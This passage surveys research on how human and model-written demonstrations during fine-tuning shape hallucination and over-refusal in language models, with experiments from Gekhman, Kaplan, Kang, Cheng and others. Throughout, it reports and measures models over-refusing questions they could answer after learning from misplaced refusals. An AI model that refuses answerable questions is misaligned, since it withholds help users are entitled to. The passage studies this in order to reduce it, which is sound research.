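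Annotators may also overuse an option that lets them avoid a question. Contractors who compared WebGPT's answers could at first flag questions that made no sense or should not be answered. Nakano and colleagues removed this option towards the end of the project because they felt contractors were using it too often.

In December 2024, Google tightened its rules on when some contractors working on its Gemini models could skip prompts. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of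 the subject. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, they could still skip a prompt only if information was missing, such as the prompt or response, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

These contractors rated Gemini's answers rather than writing demonstrations, so the change is not evidence that Gemini learned from non-experts' guesses or refusals. Google told Engadget that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, helped it measure how well its systems were working. It also said that raters judge style and format, which someone without medical training can do for a medical answer. If a company applied the same rule to people who write answers, the effect would depend largely on whether those people could search for information.

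### Specialists and chatbots

Using specialists as annotators changes the balance between over-refusal and hallucination even if the rules stay the same, because specialists can answer questions that a general annotator would skip or refuse. A pharmacologist would name the enzyme that statins block, which removes one cause of over-refusal. But they might also add details from recent trials that the model has not learned, which increases the risk of hallucination. That risk should shrink as models learn more of the specialist's field, but a specialist hired because the model performs badly in that field will keep supplying unfamiliar facts.

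*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) describes how the developers of PLLuM, a Polish language model project, employed more than 50 annotators and trained new ones for four weeks. Experienced reviewers, all with doctorates, checked the annotators' work. A reviewer who corrects an answer or fills in a missing fact adds their own knowledge to it. The model then imitates both people, and it may lack something that either of them knew.

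Annotators who are given expert material may still not understand it well. The *ClimateGPT* project chose its 99 annotators partly for their education and subject knowledge, but they struggled with the research papers and technical sections of UN climate panel reports that they were given at first. An annotator in that position may copy a claim accurately without understanding it well enough to say how certain it is.

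Annotators can also get answers from chatbots. Databricks told Dolly's contributors not to use generative AI. OpenAssistant's organizers banned volunteers who pasted in replies from ChatGPT, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". They acknowledged that these measures could not remove all ChatGPT-generated text. Both sets of rules date from 2023, so they don't show how often annotators used chatbots in 2025 or 2026.

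An annotator who copies a chatbot's answer can introduce facts that the annotator does not know and the trained model has not learned, which widens the first gap just as a web search does. Copying a chatbot's refusal can affect the gap in the other direction. OpenAssistant's organizers also searched for the phrase "knowledge cutoff after September 2021". A refusal of this kind reflects the limits of the chatbot's training text. If the new model learned from later text, it may be able to answer the question, and the copied refusal would train it to withhold the answer.

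### How many refusals people write

No one seems to have published a count of human-written "I don't know" answers in any public demonstration set. The nearest figure comes from *Cannot or Should Not?*, whose 8,650 labeled examples include 27 from Dolly, or about 0.2 percent of that dataset. More than half of the examples (4,894) came from a set of conversations with chatbots.

Dolly's contributors may have admitted ignorance more or fewer than 27 times. The researchers started with a few known refusals, searched for similar text and asked a language model to check the results, so they may have missed refusals with unusual wording. They were also collecting refusals of every kind, so the 27 may include some made on safety grounds.

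OpenAssistant was not among their sources. Becker and colleagues trained on a version of OpenAssistant with 302 refusals, but a language model wrote these when it judged that too little usable information remained in an answer. In their results, a model trained on the original human answers refused only 2 of 500 questions about real-world entities and 4 of 500 requests for biographies. This is indirect evidence that the volunteers seldom refused, although a model can refuse less often than its training data would suggest.

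A useful count would require searching for "I don't know", setting aside safety refusals and questions that nobody could answer, and then testing the base model on the remaining questions to see which ones it can answer correctly.

The second direction of the argument depends on how often annotators write refusals to questions the model can answer. Annotators have fewer occasions to write a refusal when they can search for answers, skip questions or choose their own. If refusals to questions the model can answer are very rare, an experiment that adds thousands of them could demonstrate a real effect that ordinary demonstrations hardly ever produce.

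## Experiments with answers the model does not know

Researchers can test whether unfamiliar answers cause hallucination without using annotators. They can find facts that a particular model lacks, train the model to state them, and check whether its other answers change. Gekhman and colleagues ran this experiment on PaLM 2-S, the base version of a mid-sized Google model.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

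The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions made from entries in the public database Wikidata, such as where someone was born or which country a place is in. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 kinds of question and dropped questions with more than one correct answer. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, so the model could not learn the answers to test questions during fine-tuning and had to rely on what it already knew.

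They used the 170 answers per question described earlier to sort the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | All wrong | At least one correct | 17% |
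| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District in Belize is a maybe-known fact. The model's greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital.

Every training set had 6,142 examples, with the same mix of question types. Only the share of unknown facts varied, from 0% to 100%. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and by the end the model reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer before fine-tuning. Test accuracy is a reasonable measure of this, since every fine-tuned model still fails on almost all the questions the base model could never answer.

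Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, at every stage of training. But each unknown fact took the place of a known fact that might have helped, so the loss of known facts could also explain the drop. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained a second series of models on the same sets without the unknown facts. When training stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with the unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

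This is probably because the model learns unknown facts slowly. A little training is enough to make a known answer the model's first choice, but the model has to learn an unknown answer almost from scratch. At the best epoch, it had learned most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The harm came later, as it memorized the rest of the unknown ones.

A linear regression over all the training sets and epochs summarizes the pattern:

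test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the number of known training examples the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. Accuracy is in percent, and the formula accounts for most of its variation (R² = 0.86).

When half of the training set is known and half is unknown, the model might early on have learned 90 percent of the known half and 10 percent of the unknown half, which makes K 0.45 and U 0.05. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8 percent. Once the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the prediction drops to 36.4 percent. The measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0 percent at the best epoch and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The predictions are two or three points too low, but the predicted fall of 3.4 points is close to the measured 4.2.

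Models also got worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, a model that had memorized unfamiliar locations became worse at naming the founders of organizations. The effect was weaker on these questions, with coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0 and a fall of at most 6 points instead of 14. Gekhman and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the model learns to give answers without knowledge behind them in general, much as Schulman had argued.

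### Which known facts help

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time, again with 6,142 examples, and compared the results with the natural mixture.

| Training facts | Test accuracy at best epoch | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

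Training on unknown facts alone reduced accuracy the most, and much of the loss was on facts the model had seemed to know well. Accuracy on test questions in the highly known category dropped from 95.6 percent at the best epoch to 55.8 percent after 50 epochs.

Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results of any single category. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1 to 69.9 percent and barely lowered accuracy on highly known ones. This is probably because training hardly changes an answer the model is already almost certain of, while a maybe-known fact gives it practice in choosing the correct answer over a close alternative, such as Punta Gorda over Belmopan. A developer who kept only the facts that a model always gets right would therefore discard some of the most useful demonstrations.

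Developers can also keep the unknown questions and change their answers. In the half-and-half training set, Gekhman and colleagues replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". At the best epoch, the model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong under the original labels. Longer training, which had lowered accuracy under the original labels, did not lower the accuracy of the answers this model gave. But the researchers had to test the model first to know which answers to replace.

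### How far early stopping protects

Unknown facts did little harm at the best epoch, but Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large losses in accuracy after only three epochs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught some of these biographies to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, before fine-tuning it on questions about the people. When all the training facts of one kind, such as fields of study, were new to the model, its accuracy on the facts of that kind it already knew fell by more than half.

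The losses depended on whether the training set also contained known facts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues found that replacing a small share of the known facts of one kind with new ones did little damage if they kept the rest. When they removed the rest, so that every example of that kind was new, even a small number of new facts caused a sharp fall. A pharmacologist who writes the only demonstrations about drugs, and covers only recent trials, could therefore do more harm than a colleague who mixes the same trials with textbook pharmacology.

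Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that the best point to stop training also varies between tasks. A dataset for training an assistant covers many tasks, and the model may memorize unfamiliar facts in one before it learns the format of another.

### A larger model in the annotator's place

EntityQuestions supplies an answer to every question, but annotators refuse some. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, came closer to the annotator's situation by using a larger model as the better-informed demonstrator. They put questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, two Meta base models with about 7 and 13 billion weights. If a model's reply contained a correct answer, they used that answer in the demonstration. Otherwise, they used "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model separately on its own demonstrations and on the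 13B model's.

The first set roughly matches what the 7B model knows, although one reply per question is a rough test. The second adds answers that only the larger model produced. Wee and Baghdadi tested both versions on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs. The averages over the five epochs were as follows.

| Demonstrations based on | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
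| The 7B model's knowledge | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model's knowledge | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The increase in wrong answers ranged from 44 percent after the second epoch to 234 percent after the fourth, and averaged 125 percent. Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis that mismatched knowledge causes hallucination. But correct answers rose too. The 13B demonstrations led to about 1,574 fewer refusals, about 787 more correct answers and about 787 more wrong ones. This is a net loss if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, and neutral if the two are equal.

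The 13B model's training set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", because that model answered more questions correctly. A model that learned only how often to refuse would also answer more and make more mistakes after training on that set. It is therefore unclear whether the model responded to the unfamiliar facts themselves or only to the scarcity of refusals. A control experiment could give both sets the same number of refusals and vary only which questions are refused. The difference in refusals hardly matters for predicting the effect of a better-informed annotator, because such an annotator also refuses less often.

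### Guessing, lack of room or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, revisited the first experiment and asked why learning new facts makes a model lose old ones. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these facts first reached 93 percent as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the unknown facts. Without any unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 96 percent.

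Two models with 7 to 8 billion weights also ended up scoring 11 to 12 points lower when their training included unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. In the smaller model, it fell from about 64 to 43 percent on held-out maybe-known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The model may have learned to guess, as Schulman suggested, in which case unfamiliar facts should do similar damage whatever their subject. It may lack the capacity to store the new facts without displacing old ones, in which case the damage should grow with the number of new facts. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly, in which case the damage should depend on how similar the representations are.

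They tested these predictions by teaching the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate groups, they replaced one or two pieces of each blended name with fragments of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the model's internal representations of each group were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

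| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the places had name-like labels. When they had random identifiers, it lost between 0 and 4 points at every scale. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes barely changed how many points it lost.

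This is strong evidence against the lack of room as an explanation, at least for this model and up to a million facts. The evidence against guessing is weaker. A string such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like a city name, so the model could learn to name any country when it sees such a string and still treat Milan as before. Kaplan and colleagues used the same question wording throughout, which should have helped a general habit of guessing to spread, but learned behavior can also depend on how the rest of the question looks. In Dang and colleagues' reasoning tasks, new facts lowered scores by 26 points on the task that contained them, by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, and by only 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same.

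### How one fact can disturb another

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory, a store that pairs each subject with its answer. In the simplest version, a vector k represents each subject and a vector u each answer. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of the products u kᵀ over all stored facts. The score of answer y for subject x is

s(y, x) = uᵧᵀ W kₓ

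and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Learning that a new place n is in Greece strengthens the link between kₙ and Greece. It also changes Greece's score for every old subject x by about

strength of the update × (kₙ · kₓ)

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. If it is zero, the old fact is unaffected.

Suppose a model scores Italy 3 points higher than Greece as Milan's country, and an update has a strength of 5. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 points to Greece's score for Milan, so the model puts Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.4, the update adds only 2 points and Italy stays ahead. A smaller initial lead would be easier to overturn, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

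The account correctly predicts the order of the four groups of names, but it is harder to reconcile with the number of facts in each group. In its full form, the risk to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. If the measured similarities were these overlaps, a million random identifiers would give a product of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places could not give more than 10,000, because an overlap cannot exceed 1. Yet the million identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points, and the 10,000 places caused a loss of 10.3. The relevant overlap must therefore be much smaller for identifiers than the measured 0.45, perhaps because part of that similarity is common to all the model's representations. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and this comparison suggests that it should remain qualitative until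 someone measures the relevant overlap.

### Whether the old facts are gone

A wrong answer after fine-tuning could mean that training has erased a fact or that the model can no longer reach it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found signs of damage to the stored facts. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, barely changed. A toy network with no attention layers showed the same main behavior. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts corrupted existing ones in the feed-forward layers, which previous research had identified as the main store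 of facts.

Dang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention instead. In their experiments, models that had learned new facts attended less to the person's name in a question, and their accuracy fell too. When they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, the model lost fewer known facts. But on questions about real people and places, attention to names fell further under this penalty while accuracy improved, so reduced attention to names cannot be the whole cause.

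In their most informative experiment, they trained a model on new facts and finished with a batch of known ones that made up 20 percent of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and it improved even on kinds of fact that the final batch left out. Mixing the same known facts throughout the training set helped less. The final batch could not have restored facts it left out if training had completely erased them, so at least part of the loss in these experiments came from the model failing to retrieve facts it still held. Their results may differ from those of Zucchet and colleagues because they taught a larger model to answer questions, whereas Zucchet and colleagues continued to train a tiny model on biographies.

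### Preventing the loss

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. In self-distillation, they saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts and continued training on the full set, with a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Unlike the self-distillation teachers discussed earlier, this copy has no extra information. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93 percent of the unknown facts, compared with 95 percent under ordinary training. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the probabilities was much less effective.

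The second remedy was to train only the attention layers. The model then answered 95 percent of the known training questions correctly but learned only 1 percent of the unknown facts. Its accuracy on held-out facts stayed at 93 percent. In Becker and colleagues' terms, it learned how to answer without learning the particular claims. This method was less reliable in the two larger models, where Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of weight matrix within the attention layers.

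They also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for assistants. A separate set of 229 questions covered facts that the base model had known well.

| Training on Alpaca | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Final factual accuracy | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run |
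|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

The highest factual accuracy, 86.9 percent, came after the third epoch of ordinary training. Accuracy declined only after that, so stopping there would have avoided the decline, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Stopping early sacrifices some answer quality if quality is still improving, and Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch for their AlpacaEval comparison because quality was best there. Self-distillation's 1.8-point advantage on AlpacaEval is too small to mean much, since repeated tests of the unchanged base model differed by up to 2 points.

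A penalty on the training answers may not protect the rest of an assistant's behavior. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three models already trained as assistants new facts from recent biomedical articles and technical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28 points. Their median answer on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20 because they had begun to imitate the short training answers. Fine-tuning hardly changed scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead of asking for a written answer, so much of the damage was in how the models responded.

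A penalty on the training answers, similar to Kaplan and colleagues' but weaker, reduced the average loss only to 21 points. Shi and colleagues then applied the same penalty to the assistants' own answers to general instructions, and the loss fell to 2.4 points. Alpaca already contains general instructions, which may help explain why Kaplan and colleagues' penalty preserved answer quality there. Their penalty would preserve less on a dataset made up only of short factual answers.

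### Guessing and forgetting can both occur

Kaplan and colleagues make a good case that interference causes much of the forgetting. But they count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly, whereas the guessing account mainly concerns questions that it could never answer. If a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, learning to guess should change its responses to the second group and have little effect on the first.

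Their experiments had little chance of detecting a greater willingness to guess, because the main training sets contained no refusals for the model to imitate. In Gekhman and colleagues' half-and-half experiment, the model trained on the original answers responded to 100 percent of the test questions, both at the best epoch and after 50, so it could not have guessed more often. Kaplan and colleagues' contrast between Bergadena and random identifiers therefore shows what happens to Milan, but not how willing the model has become to invent a date for the Aldersby footbridge.

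Wee and Baghdadi's models could refuse to answer. After training on a better-informed model's answers, they answered more often and made more mistakes, as the guessing account predicts. The published totals do not show how many of the new mistakes were on questions the 7B model had previously answered correctly, so some could be due to forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues' finding that models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of their unfamiliar training examples, which favors the guessing account.

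Models may start guessing before they are trained on demonstrations. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their model began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning, it also made confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Demonstrations with answers the model does not know might then strengthen this existing tendency, or do nothing to correct it.

An experiment that separates the two effects should start with a model that already refuses many questions it cannot answer, so guessing has room to increase. Researchers would give copies of this model the same number of demonstrations, some with known facts and some with unknown ones, and vary how closely the unknown subjects resemble familiar ones. Real but obscure names would be better than random identifiers, which the model can recognize as a special case. Every copy should see the same number of refusals,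 so differences in how often they appear cannot explain the result.

The test would then measure two kinds of error in each copy. If interference is the cause, the model should give more wrong answers to questions it used to get right, especially when the new subjects resemble the old ones. If the model has learned to guess, it should invent more answers to questions it used to refuse, even on subjects that have little in common with the new facts. Adding Kaplan and colleagues' form of self-distillation would help separate the two explanations. If the saved copy was trained only on answered questions, the penalty should protect old facts but leave the habit of answering unchanged. A saved copy that refuses appropriately might preserve both the old facts and the refusals.

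None of these studies used answers that human annotators wrote as demonstrations. The training answers came from Wikidata, invented biographies and places, technical documents, or other models, and many of the demonstrations contained a single short fact. The worst losses also followed long training or training sets in which most or all of the facts of one kind were new to the model. Becker and colleagues' test of OpenAssistant suggests that this human-written dataset has a much smaller share of unknown facts. But a long human answer can contain many claims, so even if only a modest share of claims are unknown, most demonstrations could include at least one.

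## Experiments with refusals that reflect someone else's ignorance

A direct test would train a model on refusals written by annotators who could not answer questions that the model could. No one appears to have published such a test. Becker and colleagues came closest by training on volunteers' demonstrations, but a language model wrote the refusals in their data. The two main experiments use a stand-in for the uninformed annotator. One assigns refusals to questions regardless of what the model knows, and the other assigns them based on a second model's mistakes.

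### Moving refusals without changing their number

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They first gave the model a few solved examples and drew 12 answers to each question. If more than six were wrong, they called the question unfamiliar. They then trained three models, each on different answers to the questions.

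| Training answers | Behavior on new questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly correct on familiar questions, with more wrong answers as questions became less familiar |
| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, the correct answer to the rest | Mostly correct on familiar questions, with more refusals as questions became less familiar |
| Equally many "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | A mixture of answers and refusals that did not vary with familiarity |

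The second and third models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference between them comes from which questions were paired with refusals. The second model's behavior shows that Llama 2 7B has some usable signal of which facts it has learned. The third model started from the same weights and presumably had the same signal, but its training answers didn't depend on it.

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and 400 of the training answers are refusals. If all the refusals fall on the questions it can't answer, a model that imitates the training answers perfectly will answer the 600 and refuse the 400. If they fall at random, it will refuse 240 questions it could have answered and attempt 240 it could not. Misplaced refusals therefore cause over-refusal and fail to prevent hallucination.

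Random placement is an extreme case, since annotators' refusals probably match the model's ignorance better than chance. Facts too obscure to appear in the model's training text are often ones few people know. But the third model's results show that a dataset can contain plenty of refusals without teaching a model when to refuse.

### What the model falls back on

Kang and colleagues explain their results with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". When a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best single guess for all of them is

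P_unf = arg min_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the answer or reward attached to example i, and L is the loss. P does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is smallest when P matches the frequencies of the answers in these examples. If 40 of 100 unfamiliar examples have the answer "I don't know" and the other 60 each have a different name, a model that ignores the question minimizes its loss by refusing 40 percent of the time and giving a name otherwise.

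They checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, by measuring the probability the models gave each letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70 percent. One training set had correct answers spread evenly over A to D, while the other had only unfamiliar questions whose answers were B or C, split evenly. Both trained models favored the correct letter on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the model trained on the first set drifted toward equal probabilities for all four letters, and the other drifted toward an even split between B and C.

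The fallback can thus be an arbitrary habit, not just a refusal or a plausible invention, provided it appears in the training answers to unfamiliar questions. This supports Schulman's account of hallucination. It also means that an annotator's refusals are useful on questions that neither the annotator nor the model can answer.

Over-refusal concerns familiar questions, which the formula does not cover. But as in the earlier illustration, a model that cannot predict which of them the annotators refused will refuse them at the annotators' overall refusal rate. The third TriviaQA model behaved much like this. Kang and colleagues caution that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions best and that many real questions are partly familiar.

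### Labels borrowed from another model

Cheng and colleagues came closer to simulating an annotator who has knowledge gaps of their own by using a second model's mistakes to decide which questions got refusals. They started with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, and applied their ten-out-of-ten test to about 79,000 TriviaQA training questions. The demonstration for each question that passed was one of the model's own correct answers, and the demonstration for each of the others was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

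They also built datasets in the same way from two other assistants of similar size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and trained Llama on them. Llama learned to refuse questions that Mistral or Baichuan had answered wrongly at least once in ten tries, whether or not Llama could answer them. The table gives the results as shares of the 11,313 test questions.

| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Refusals of known questions | Refusals of unknown questions | Wrong answers |
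|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.57% | 19.24% | 46.19% | 6.00% |
| Mistral | 18.35% | 27.68% | 50.65% | 3.31% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 36.37% | 53.07% | 1.71% |

Before this training, Llama knew the answers to 45.05 percent of the test questions by the ten-out-of-ten rule. Of the questions it knew, it therefore refused about 43 percent after training on its own labels, 61 percent after training on Mistral's and 81 percent after training on Baichuan's. (Correct answers and refusals of known questions add up to slightly more than 45.05 percent in the first row because some of the correct answers were to questions that Llama had not answered correctly all ten times.) Another model's ignorance cannot explain the 43 percent, but the higher refusal rates came with the labels taken from other models.

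Wrong answers also became rarer, but mainly because Llama answered fewer questions. When it answered, it was right 83 percent of the time after training on its own labels, 85 percent on Mistral's and 84 percent on Baichuan's. The version trained on Baichuan's labels gave far fewer answers, and they were hardly more reliable.

### More refusals, or refusals in the wrong places?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels specific to it to learn to refuse questions whose answers it does not know. But the datasets borrowed from other models also contained more refusals, as they acknowledge, and a model trained on more refusals will refuse more often whether or not it knows the answer.

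The published totals allow a rough separation of the two effects. With Llama's own labels, 46.19 percent of all questions were unknown ones that it refused, and another 8.76 percent were unknown ones that it answered, so its odds of refusing an unknown question were 5.3 to 1. Its odds of refusing a known question were 0.75 to 1, which makes the ratio between the two odds 7.1. That ratio was 7.4 with Mistral's labels and 6.7 with Baichuan's. By this measure, Llama distinguished known from unknown questions about equally well in all three cases but became more reluctant to answer.

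Another standard measure of discrimination, d′ from signal detection theory, falls slightly from 1.18 with Llama's own labels to 1.13 with Mistral's, and more sharply to 0.95 with Baichuan's. Baichuan's labels may therefore have caused some confusion about what to refuse, but most of the extra over-refusal seems to result from the number of refusals in the labels. A cleaner test would discard some of Mistral's refusals until their share matched the share in Llama's own labels.

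The strict cut-off may have inflated that number. A model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting ten out of ten, so a model with more variable answers gets more "unknown" labels even if it has as much knowledge. With Llama's own labels, raising the cut-off increased correct refusals by more than it reduced correct answers, which Cheng and colleagues count as greater truthfulness. Part of that gain may come only from counting more refusals as correct.

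Similar models also tend to fail on the same questions, which would explain why using another model's labels blurred the distinction so little. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 7 to 9 billion weights. For any two of them, either both could give the correct answer or neither could on about 80 percent of factual questions. Another model's labels are therefore mostly right for the model in training, at least on popular trivia. The overlap was lower for the obscure Arabic Wikipedia facts that Aijaz and colleagues tested.

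Cheng and colleagues also had another reason to prefer a model's own labels, which was to have the model consult its internal knowledge instead of learning which kinds of question to refuse. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much a model gains from access to its own knowledge. When trained to predict which MMLU questions Llama3-70B would answer correctly, Llama itself was right 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-72B was right 78.2 percent of the time. This suggests that much of what a model learns from such labels is which questions are hard in general. It does not show that Qwen's record would have worked as well as Llama's, because both models learned from Llama's.

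Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for self-knowledge, but only on some factual questions. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether an answer would be correct. Across all questions, activations from another model often worked as well as the model's own. The model's own activations were consistently better, by about 5 percent, on factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Labels borrowed from the other model are wrong on exactly these questions. The advantage did not appear in mathematics.

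Kang and colleagues kept the number of refusals fixed, so their result is better evidence that it matters which questions get refusals. Cheng and colleagues' result is better evidence of how much a model can over-refuse when a less consistent or less knowledgeable model supplies the labels. Human annotators could resemble either case. If the gaps in their knowledge are largely unrelated to the model's, they will write refusals for the wrong questions, and if they know much less than the model, they will also write too many.

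### Restoring answers with preferences

Further training can reverse some of the over-refusal. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on half of its own dataset, then built pairs from its sampled answers to the other half. They ranked a correct reply above a refusal for questions Llama could answer correctly, and a refusal above a wrong reply for the rest.

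Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate scoring model, raised correct answers from 28.57 to 39.30 percent of all questions. Correct refusals of unknown questions fell by less, from 46.19 to 38.59 percent. Two methods that used a scoring model gave similar results. Sampling ten answers and keeping the highest-scoring one produced 38.37 percent correct answers, and reinforcement learning produced 35.90 percent.

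The trade-off was less favorable on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that Llama had not trained on. There, DPO raised correct answers from 15.93 to 20.91 percent but lowered correct refusals from 53.99 to 45.60 percent.

All these pairs came from tests of Llama itself, so the experiment does not show whether preference training could repair the damage from Mistral's or Baichuan's labels. It also depended on an answer key. Without one, an annotator who has never heard of HMG-CoA reductase cannot mark it as better than "I don't know". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* (2025) describes a related problem with human preference data. People who judge a refusal cannot see whether the model could have answered, so they may approve of the refusal equally in either case.

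### Rewards and the 60 percent threshold

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and MMLU, using two scoring schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first also deducted 3 points for a refusal, while the second deducted nothing.

Under the first scheme, a refusal loses as many points as an error, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Under the second, an error loses 1.5 times as many points as a correct answer gains, so the threshold for answering, by the earlier formula, is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent. A random guess among MMLU's four options earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than refusing under the first scheme but worse than refusing under the second. As expected, when questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme guessed more, while those trained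 with the second refused more.

The models in these experiments had already learned to refuse before reinforcement learning began, 40 percent of the time on TriviaQA and half the time on MMLU. This met Goldberg's condition that a model must sometimes refuse before a score can reinforce refusing. If those initial refusals had little to do with what the model knew, the second scheme corrected a problem much like the one uninformed annotators would cause. Kang and colleagues report only the overall refusal rates, which don't show whether this was the case.

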